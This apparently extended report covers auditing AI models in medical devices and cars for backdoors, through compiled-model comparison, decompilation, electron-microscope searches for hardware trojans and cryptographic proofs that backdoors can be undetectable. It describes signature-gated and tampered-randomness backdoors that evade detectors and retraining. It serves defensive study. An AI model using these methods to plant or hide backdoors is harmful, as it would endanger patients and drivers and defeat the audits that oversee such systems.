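An auditor testing a finished device may have access to neither version of the model. A lesion detector, for example, might display only a box on a screen, with no score to show how close the decision was. The auditor can still look for close decisions by blending a scan that the device leaves unmarked with one that it marks, then repeatedly halving the range of blends in which the result changes. Twenty halvings narrow that range to about one part in a million, if the file format allows such small steps.

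This doesn't work if the auditor can only give the model inputs through a sensor. An auditor can show a car's camera a picture on a monitor, but the lighting and the camera's noise change the pixel values every time. One brightness step in a common image format is also about 0.4% of the full range, so the auditor can't reliably produce a near tie of one millionth.

Speed is another limit. DeBackdoor's search by queries alone would take about 11 hours at five images a second, but 23 days on a device that needs ten seconds per scan.

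Reading the model out of the device may fail too. Claroty could read the Contec monitor's memory chip because the files on it were not encrypted. If a supplier encrypts the model so that only the device's processor can decrypt it, an auditor who copies the memory gets unreadable data. Manufacturers also often lock the debug ports, the connections engineers use to read a chip's memory during development. Companies have legitimate reasons for both measures, which also stop rivals from copying the model and intruders from changing it.

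Encryption can also prevent a hospital from comparing hashes. If every device has its own key, the encrypted files differ even when the models inside are identical. The hospital could ask the supplier for one unlocked unit, but would then need evidence that the sealed units run the same model. Running the same scans through both kinds of unit is a useful check, but it would not expose a sealed unit whose model behaves differently only when a trigger is present.

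### Testing on the real chip

Testing the compiled model on the accelerator used in the medical device or vehicle covers all changes introduced by the compiler, quantization or the chip. A simulator or a similar chip is a poor substitute, since about 4% of the answers from Shin's 8-bit model changed from one chip to another.

The auditor should test the whole device, not just the accelerator. When Shin compiled an object detector for the DEEPX accelerator, the company's compiler put only part of the model on the accelerator and left the rest to the ordinary processor beside it. The ordinary processor's part took about 88% of the running time. Testing the accelerator alone would have missed everything the other processor computed.

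The main drawback is that the auditor loses trigger inversion, the best search method. This method requires calculating how small changes to an image affect the score, and Chen and colleagues point out that compiled models usually lack the functions for this. The auditor can then search only by querying the model, which is slower.

### Comparing it with a reference version

An auditor who also has the original model can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. According to *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026), the vendor's tools do not report what a finished build computes, so checking it requires a reference such as the original model.

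Ordinary test images are a weak way to compare the deployed model with the inspected one. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated a compiler fault by altering the weights in one layer of an image classifier. A 2% error changed none of 1,000 test decisions, a 20% error changed one, and a 120% error changed only 18.

Their method instead takes one image, adds different random noise to it thousands of times and counts how often the two versions disagree. The 20% error raised the rate of disagreement about eightfold, and the method rejected the faulty model on 16 of 30 images. It also rejected builds containing two real compiler bugs, but ordinary testing would have found those too, because they changed 52 and 1,942 of 10,000 test decisions. The second bug barely affected some images, and the faulty build passed on three of 30, so an auditor should repeat the comparison around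 many images.

To show that the two versions disagreed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 noisy copies of an image, Li and colleagues typically needed about 13,000 runs of each version. A device that processes five images a second would need about 44 minutes for each original image, and one that takes ten seconds per image would need 37 hours.

Random noise is also very unlikely to contain an exact trigger. Comparing the versions can reveal only what changed between them, so a backdoor already in the original weights would go undetected.

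The auditor must also give both versions exactly the same input. Some vendors build image scaling and the removal of overlapping detections into the compiled model, as *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) describes, so an auditor who scales the image first would scale it twice. Shin found that changing how images were resized and cropped affected a model's accuracy about nine times as much as quantization did.

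Auditors also have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a strict limit produces false alarms. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), an account of testing the compiler for Google's TPU chips, reports that early comparisons produced far more false alarms than real bugs, partly because of harmless rounding. It warns that even a 5% false-alarm rate is enough to make engineers ignore the results.

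A check that allows large differences between models' outputs can miss real changes. In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a model on a Hailo-8L, a low-cost 8-bit accelerator. The model turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can match them to questions. The usual way to compare two lists is to treat them as directions and measure the angle between them. A check against the full-precision model had to allow angles of about 38 degrees to accept nearly all of the chip's untampered results. By their analysis, an attacker who stayed within that limit could push the correct passage out of first place for essentially every question they tested.

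Even the smallest useful limit can be too loose to catch some faults. A separate study of language models, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026), introduced five kinds of rounding fault into the last step of a calculation. No check detected four of them, because they never moved a result by more than one step of the number format, and ordinary rounding can do the same. Such a small fault would seldom change a decision, but it could when two options score almost equally.

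Comparing outputs exactly avoids the need to set a limit on acceptable differences. The Hailo-8L chip returned bit-for-bit identical results when Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated 256 inputs, changed how many they ran together and restarted the program. An auditor could therefore compile the inspected weights, run them on the same chip and investigate any difference in output from the supplier's version. The researchers had only one chip, so nobody yet knows whether a second Hailo-8L would return the same bits.

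For now, an auditor who wants an exact comparison needs the same kind of chip as the device. In the language model study, restricting the scales to powers of two made two sets of routines on one graphics chip agree exactly. When Shin tried this on the Intel processor and the Raspberry Pi, it reduced their agreement. They had agreed on 958 of 1,000 images, but with the restriction they agreed on 869 or 919, depending on how the scales were rounded.

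### Rebuilding the model with the buyer's own tools

The buyer could also compile the inspected weights independently and install the result. That would exclude any change the supplier made during compilation. Childress and colleagues describe scans that found dormant branches in models after a tampered tool had added them during export. A rebuild would leave such branches out.

The buyer can rarely choose the tools, because each accelerator tends to work only with its maker's compiler. Shin quantized an image classifier independently and submitted it to two of these compilers. DEEPX's compiler rejected it. Qualcomm's accepted it without reporting an error, but the Hexagon accelerator did not use Shin's quantization scales, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. When Shin used each company's tools to quantize the model, accuracy was 76.6% on DEEPX and 73.5% on Qualcomm.

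The buyer should test a rebuilt model on the device before using it, because a milder form of the same silent failure might be harder to notice than a fall to 0.5%.

Rebuilding the model with the chip maker's closed compiler is still useful if the chip maker and the model supplier are different companies. A hospital that gets the compiler directly from Qualcomm avoids relying on a copy that the model supplier might have altered. It still has to trust Qualcomm, because a matching build would not expose a backdoor that the compiler inserts every time, just as it would not have in Banbury.

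Rebuilding with an honest compiler may also fail if the supplier designed the model to change when compiled. Different settings might help because, as Yang and colleagues point out, small differences in rounding can strongly affect whether a quantization backdoor works. But new settings can also change the model's ordinary decisions, so the hospital would have to validate it again and might need the regulator's approval.

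A mathematical proof that the original and compiled models always make the same decisions would remove much of this uncertainty. But according to Chen and colleagues, existing proof methods cover only a few kinds of compiler step and check for logic errors, whereas rounding differences arise even when the logic is correct. AI may speed up the search for ordinary compiler bugs. The TPU compiler's testers found AI agents very effective at detecting bugs and writing verified fixes, once they steered the agents away from obvious crashes and toward silent numerical errors.

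### Recovering a model from its compiled form

If the supplier won't provide the weights but the auditor can read the compiled file, a decompiler may be able to reconstruct the model. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and Wang, 2022) describes a decompiler for the type of processor found in most desktop computers. It identifies each operation, works out how the operations connect and recovers weights nearly identical to the originals. When the researchers recompiled a recovered model, it behaved identically to the original file. An auditor could run weight analysis or trigger inversion on the recovered model.

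Models compiled for accelerators are harder to decompile. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a newer decompiler that uses a language model to help interpret the code, supports more kinds of processor and can handle quantized models. But it recovers quantized weights partly by training on a small set of examples, so the recovered model behaves very similarly to the original without being an exact copy.

Training a copy to match the device on ordinary scans doesn't train it to match on scans that contain an unknown trigger, so the copy could be clean while the device has a backdoor. Retraining could also add natural triggers that the device doesn't have. Auditors should therefore test the device with any trigger they find in the copy, but they learn little about the device if they find none.

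## A test of chip inspection: searching silicon for added circuits

An auditor who has checked a model's weights and its compiled version still has to trust the accelerator that runs it. Someone may have added or altered a circuit so that the chip occasionally does something not in its specification. Researchers call such a change a hardware trojan. In 2023 a team from Germany and Belgium tested whether an electron microscope could reveal such changes in finished chips, and found 37 of 40. But the method requires a layout file that the auditor trusts, and it destroys the chip.

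### Where a malicious circuit can enter

Engineers describe a chip in a language much like program code. Software turns this description into a network of logic cells, small standard circuits that each do one simple operation, such as outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1. The software then produces a layout file giving the exact position of every shape on every layer of the chip. The design company sends this file to a factory, usually owned by another company.

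*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes several points at which an attacker could interfere, and a single dishonest party is often enough. The designer could add the circuit, as could a company that licenses ready-made blocks to the designer, such as a complete AI accelerator to include in a larger chip. Someone could also intercept the design files on their way to the factory or change them inside it.

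Manufacturers test chips by feeding them prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected results. This works well for finding broken transistors and wires, but a malicious circuit that waits for a rare trigger does nothing during the test. The trigger, like a small patch in an image, can have too many possible values for a tester to try them all. An auditor can also look for unusual power consumption. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend both kinds of test because they are cheap, but warn that they offer only limited assurance against rarely triggered circuits.

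Warnecke and colleagues showed that an accelerator's hardware can alter a model as it runs, even though the model's file is clean. An auditor cannot detect this by inspecting the file, whether by searching the weights for triggers, comparing hashes or rebuilding the compiled model. Testing the compiled model on the device's own chip covers the hardware, but only for the inputs the auditor tries. A carmaker could instead run the same model on accelerators from two suppliers and compare their outputs on the road, which might expose the change when the trigger appears. But untampered chips also disagree on some images, so most of the alarms would be false.

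### How the two teams worked

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four research chips that Moos had designed and sent out for manufacture, so they had both the chips and the layout files. Because they couldn't alter finished chips, the red team altered the files, making ten changes at random positions in each. At four of these positions, the team replaced a logic cell in the file with filler, which does nothing, so the real chip appeared to contain an extra cell. At the other six, it replaced the logic cell with a different one. The blue team had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

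Logic cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, beneath the metal wiring, so the blue team imaged them from the back. It milled silicon off the back of each chip, removed the rest with a chemical and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software then joined the pictures and lined them up with the layout.

Logic cells contain vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. Dots where the layout had only filler indicated an added cell. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with a reference cell that had the same label in the layout and flagged any that looked different.

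The table lists the chips from oldest to newest technology. The nanometer (nm) figures are names of manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean smaller circuits.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
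| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The 517 false alarms amount to about one per 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check each one in the pictures. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from a microscope designed for imaging chips.

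The method does not depend on what the chip computes, so it should work on an AI accelerator. But these chips were small, and the area inspected on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimeter. At the same rates, a 50-square-millimeter accelerator would need about eleven weeks of microscope time and produce about 19,000 false alarms, so a hospital could not routinely inspect its devices this way.

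### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell into one clean reference showing where its vias should be. Their software flagged a cell if it matched the reference for another type better than the reference for the type in the layout. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed.

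False alarms decreased less consistently. They fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, counting only replaced cells. On the 40 nm chip they rose from 11 to 16, and on the 65 nm chip from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

Finding 24 out of 24 is also limited evidence that the method is reliable, because the red team had not chosen replacements that would be hard to see. Some cells with different functions have their vias in the same places. The researchers found five such pairs in the 28 nm technology and one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm technologies. They also showed, in a processor design they never manufactured, that an attacker could create a working backdoor using only look-alike cells. Sharper pictures would not help, because the resemblance comes from the design of the cells.

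The chip's designer can avoid most of the risk by not using those cells. In the 28 nm processor, excluding nine types of cell increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A device maker that commissions its own accelerator could require this exclusion in the design contract with almost no effect on area or power use. A buyer of a finished device can't, because the chip has already been designed.

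### Newer chips

The smallest circuits in this experiment belong to a generation that reached the market around 2011, and many accelerators in current cars are much newer. Electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometers, but they show only the surface, so a full three-dimensional image requires removing the chip one thin layer at a time.

X-rays can pass through the layers. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how researchers in Switzerland imaged part of a modern commercial chip in 2024 with a resolution of 4 nanometers, fine enough to show individual transistors. They had to cut out a sample less than five micrometers across and use a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very intense X-rays. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the machine could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables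 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). But imaging the roughly 50,000 pieces of that size in a square millimeter of chip would take almost six years at one an hour.

Researchers used another of the Swiss institute's X-ray methods, which doesn't require cutting out a sample, to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory performs far less well. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a scan of a 130 nm chip, a generation older than any in the 2023 experiment. The scan took just over ten hours to cover the volume of a cube about 11 micrometers on a side, although under two hours might have been enough. Commercial X-ray tools typically resolve details of 300 nanometers or more. No one has yet published a test like the 2023 one, with hidden changes and a full count of misses, on a chip of a recent generation.

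### The layout file and the missing chip

Comparing a chip with its layout file can reveal only differences between the two. If a malicious circuit is already in the file, the chip will pass. Puschner and colleagues therefore assumed the design was trustworthy and looked only for changes made during transport or manufacture. That was reasonable because a member of the team had designed the chips.

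A hospital or carmaker checking a foreign accelerator would need the layout file from the accelerator's maker, which may be the company it suspects. The maker has good reason to refuse, since a rival could use the file to copy the chip. The engineers who inspected Huawei's software also depended on files from the supplier, but they could read the source code. A layout file contains only shapes, so an auditor who distrusts the designer would have to reconstruct the circuit and work out what it does. Warnecke and colleagues describe this approach as challenging but consider it the only viable one if the attacker is the designer or the supplier of a licensed block.

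Chip imaging is therefore most useful to a company that designed its own accelerator and had it made abroad. It gives much less protection to a hospital that buys the finished device.

Inspection destroys the chip, so the inspected chip never goes into a device. A factory prints the layers of a chip using a set of masks, a little like photographic negatives, and every chip made from the same masks shares any change in them. One destroyed sample can therefore be good evidence about the rest of its batch. But the auditor has to establish that the installed chip came from that batch, and an attacker can forge the markings on the package. If an attacker had slipped altered chips into only 1% of devices, a sample of five chips would have about a 5% chance of including an altered one. The auditor would need to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance.

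### Three disputed claims

In May 2012 a draft paper by Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of the research company Quo Vadis Labs became public by accident. They had found what they called a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip used in military and industrial systems. Buyers program the chip's circuits themselves. With physical access and a secret key, an attacker could read out a buyer's design or reprogram the chip. The researchers extracted the key in a day and found it was the same in four chip families.

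The American company Microsemi sold the chip, which was designed in the US and manufactured in China, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). Commentators quickly blamed the Chinese factory. Skorobogatov replies in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and Woods never said the factory was responsible.

Microsemi denied that the chip had a backdoor but also said it had been unable to confirm or deny the researchers' findings, Evertiq reported. The company said that it disabled an internal test facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter the facility without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that this protection worked only if the customer also set a special fuse, and that Microsemi did not tell its customers this. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later confirmed that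 the two researchers had found its factory test interface. The hidden access was therefore apparently real, and only a new chip design could remove it, but nobody has shown that it was meant for attacks. Comparing the chip with its layout would presumably not have revealed the interface, because it was part of the design.

The second claim dates from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine relied on anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which examined sample boards and found no malicious hardware.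 Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the allegedly altered boards, so the claim remains unproven. A change to a board is far easier to check for than a change inside a chip, because an inspector can photograph or X-ray the board without destroying it and compare it with the plans or another board.

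The third claim involves the ESP32, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip from the Shanghai company Espressif. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the chip. The company was referring to 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read and change the device's memory, according to INCIBE's *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*. Within days, Tarlogic decided that "hidden feature" was a better term than "backdoor" (Security Affairs, 2025). It maintained that attackers could use the commands to hide malicious code in the chip.

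Espressif (2025) disputed the original description, saying the commands were for internal testing. It promised a software update to disable them and said they were accessible only in the original ESP32 series (All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway*). According to CyberInsider, Bluetooth chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments have similar commands, so including them is a common engineering practice and weak evidence of bad intent.

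The commands do exist, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, classifies them as "Hidden Functionality". Software already running on the device normally issues them, so they don't by themselves give an outsider access. As with the Contec monitor, the evidence supports a hidden behavior but not a deliberate backdoor.

None of the three claims involves an AI model, but someone with undocumented write access to the chip memory that holds a model's weights can change the model after the audit. An auditor should therefore ask the chipmaker for a full list of the chip's test and debugging functions, and check that the device maker has disabled them.

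### Trusted factories and split manufacturing

A company worried that a factory might alter its chips can use one that it or its government has vetted. The US Defense Department has paid for access to such factories since the 2000s. A factory for the newest chips costs well over $10 billion and needs huge sales to recover that cost. Trusted factories have often used older technology, which would make an accelerator slower or use more power. Warnecke and colleagues link the difficulty of verifying chips to the US and European chips acts, which subsidize domestic manufacturing. The American act provides $39 billion for this, though it also has economic aims. A trusted factory would still manufacture any malicious circuit already in the design.

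In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which require the most advanced equipment, and a trusted factory then adds the upper layers. People at the first factory never see the complete circuit, so it is harder for them to work out where a malicious change would be useful.

The two factories have to align their layers very precisely and ship partly finished wafers between them, which adds time and spoils some of the chips. It can also be hard to tell which factory caused a defect. Designers often have to route more connections through the upper layers to hide them, which makes the chip larger or slower. The protection is still incomplete, because researchers have inferred much of the missing wiring from the part the first factory makes.

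A designer who keeps the same factory can also make the chip harder to alter. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines logic locking, which makes the chip work correctly only with a secret key, and a layout that leaves little room for extra circuits. Alternatively, the buyer can run the model on a programmable chip such as the ProASIC3. The factory then doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load, so it can't easily target that circuit, but the chip will usually be slower and less efficient than a dedicated accelerator. A programmable chip can also have hidden functions of its own, as Microsemi's customers learned.

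## Backdoors that inspection cannot find: the cryptographic results

Trigger searches and chip imaging miss some backdoors because the tools are slow, expensive or imprecise, and better tools might find them. Other backdoors can never be found by any practical tool, as long as some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this in two theorems. The first covers any classifier if auditors judge it only by its outputs, while the second covers auditors who can read every weight, but only for a few simple kinds of model.

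"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. It can then charge applicants to learn which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan. The supplier of a lesion detector might similarly change its result by altering a few pixel values in a scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice.

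### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no feasible computation can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest supplier would have trained. Suppose an auditor has a test *T* that either flags a model or clears it. The test's advantage is

|P(*T* flags a backdoored model) − P(*T* flags an honest model)|.

Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every feasible test has an advantage of practically 0. In TrojAI's terms, every feasible detector, including any not yet invented, would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5.

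"Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possible key is not feasible, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work. The theorems therefore describe what happens as models and keys get larger. They don't give the model or key size at which an auditor could no longer find a backdoor in a particular lesion detector.

### A check that only the key holder can pass

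The first theorem relies on digital signatures, which device makers also use to prove that an update came from them. The signer keeps one key secret and makes another public. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one.

A supplier could give a classifier an extra component that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. No ordinary scan will contain one, so the classifier answers normally on those scans. When an input does contain a valid signature, the supplier controls the answer.

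An auditor who can only query the classifier would have to guess a valid signature. Common signature schemes aim to make a forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. DeBackdoor's method of gradually improving a trigger would not help, because an almost correct signature fails just as a random one does.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Online banking and software signing also depend on them.

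Reading the model's code would help only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the extra component, so an auditor with the architecture and weights might notice it, but could not find an input that sets off the backdoor, because the public key can check signatures but not create them. In a compiled model without its original structure and labels, the component itself could be hard to spot.

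A hospital that caught one attack could not use it to work out other triggers, since seeing valid signatures does not help anyone forge a new one. Retraining might not help either. The team proved that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that ordinary training steps leave its weights exactly as they were. (An auditor who tried to retrain such a model and saw no change at all would have good reason to be suspicious.)

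*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of this backdoor for image classification. It worked, and users without the key could not detect or copy it by querying the model. But the signature check added considerable computation, so an unexplained delay might reveal the backdoor on a device with a small accelerator.

### When the weights do not help either

The second theorem covers a method called random Fourier features. For an input *x*, the model computes

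*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))).

The supplier draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*. The sign of the total gives the answer, such as "lesion" or "no lesion".

A dishonest supplier can run this method faithfully on the buyer's training data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. The tampered numbers still look random but contain a faint pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. An auditor who examines the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still has no feasible way to tell whether the pattern is there.

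The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in feasible time. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, using a different assumption.

This backdoor's trigger is the same change for every input, a weakness that the signature version lacks. A hospital that kept both the scanner's original image and the altered one could obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

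*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more basic problem with the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the supplier's. The key therefore gives the supplier no special power, and an auditor could reject the model simply for being too easy to fool.

### How close this comes to a real vision model

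The second theorem does not cover a pedestrian detector, because a detector has many layers and training normally adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called this theorem a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Neither theorem is evidence that such backdoors are common or that any supplier has used one.

Two results from 2026 come closer to real vision models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to pre-trained image classifiers of standard design. They tested three architectures on three sets of images, including German traffic signs. On a set of general photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across all the tests, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Retraining on clean images weakened the backdoor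 in only some cases.

The proof shows only that nobody can feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. It does not cover comparisons with the original trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy model because it gives the same answers as the original. But an auditor could reasonably ask why the supplier added noise, and signed copies of the weights saved during training would show that the delivered file was different. The backdoored models also lost 1.5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. A drop from 95% to 90% doubles the errors, although a buyer who never saw the original might not notice the loss.

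Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the honest and backdoored models apart. The supplier holds a key that lets it make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, and finding such a pair without the key is infeasible. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model treated a picture of an ankle boot and an altered version of it as much more alike than pictures of two ordinary ankle boots. Such a backdoor would matter most for systems that match images, such as face recognition. In most vision models the first layer is trained, so the proof does not apply to them.

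The honest models in this proof also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows what they are. The auditor is therefore trying to find out whether the supplier knows such a pair, and the model may contain almost no sign of that.

| Result | Models covered | What the auditor may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Outputs only | Reading the model may reveal the extra component |
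| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Simple models with one layer of random features | Weights, training data and random numbers | Does not cover typical vision models |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Standard image classifiers | All weights | Compares the model with a noisy version of the original |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights, with unlimited computing | Most vision models train their first layer |

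Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to more general neural networks and to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical.

### Backdoors planted through training labels

An attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026) gives a short argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the backdoor works, the training process has learned the rule from those examples. An auditor with 10,000 labeled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complicated for the auditor to learn this way, it is also too complicated for the model, and the backdoor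 fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters each. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

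| Rule | Backdoored models | Auditor's models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still classified more than 80% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule.

An auditor's main difficulty is getting examples of triggers. Kaneko also tried to collect them with a trigger inversion method, testing it on backdoors that activate only when several strings of text appear together. The method worked with up to eight strings and mostly failed with ten. Even when it worked, it often needed more examples than the attacker had used.

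The result also does not cover suppliers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It is therefore more reassuring about a contractor who mislabels scans than about a dishonest company that controls the whole training process.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a possible backdoor without first detecting it to washing hands without checking for germs, which does no harm if there are none. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on the 2022 theorems.

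A program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs illustrates the idea. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1%. Someone who had planted a wrong answer for *x* + *y* would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program to add *x* and *y* directly.

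If a model's correct answers are nearly a linear function of its inputs, the method picks two random inputs that lie on a line with the input of interest and uses the model's answers there to predict the correct answer for the input of interest. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the predictions. The auditor doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the trigger, so in principle this would work on a sealed device.

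The method would not work on a lesion detector, because no simple formula relates the brightness of a scan's pixels to whether it shows a tumor, and the proof assumes inputs spread evenly over a known range, which real scans are not. The error also grows with the number of input values. For a grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the basic guarantee requires the supplied model's usual error to be about a million times smaller than the error the hospital will accept. An improved version loosens this requirement if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. The method seems better suited to a device that calculates one value from a few measurements. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

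The 2022 team had suggested a simpler defense: run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This protects against a trigger only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes to the input. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and if a hospital responds by adding more noise, that noise may hide small lesions.

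### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize a trigger when the device receives one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses an honest model, and an ordinary input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker makes a backdoored model whose output differs from the honest model's on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which.

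With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability of roughly 1 − *d*ε, ignoring a constant factor. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible way. If *d* is one million, the defense is reliable when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because the defender can train fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. Most samples will contain no backdoored inputs, so the fresh models' majority answer on the trigger will usually differ from the suspect model's.

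With realistic computing power, this works for any kind of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It is impossible for programs in general if secure obfuscation exists, and cryptographers have good reason to believe it does.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster check. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 questions deep (1,000/2³⁰), so an input that does is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar checks for other models but know of few examples.

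The game favors the defender in one respect, because the trigger is random, whereas a real attacker would choose it. According to the paper, defense would otherwise be too hard. But the defender has less information than an auditor might. In the case where defense is impossible, a defender who knew the secret number used to build the model could easily recognize the trigger.

### Constants that could hide a key

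Cryptographers had already faced the problem of numbers from a US agency that might hide a secret. In 2006 the standards institute NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, developed with the National Security Agency (NSA). Programs use such generators to create encryption keys. A generator updates a secret internal state at every step, and anyone who learns that state can predict all later output.

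The standard included two constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. The points on such a curve can be added together. It is easy to choose a number *d* and add *Q* to itself until there are *d* copies, giving

*P* = *dQ*.

Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is infeasible, but whoever created the constants this way would know *d* and could use it to recover the internal state from a short stretch of output.

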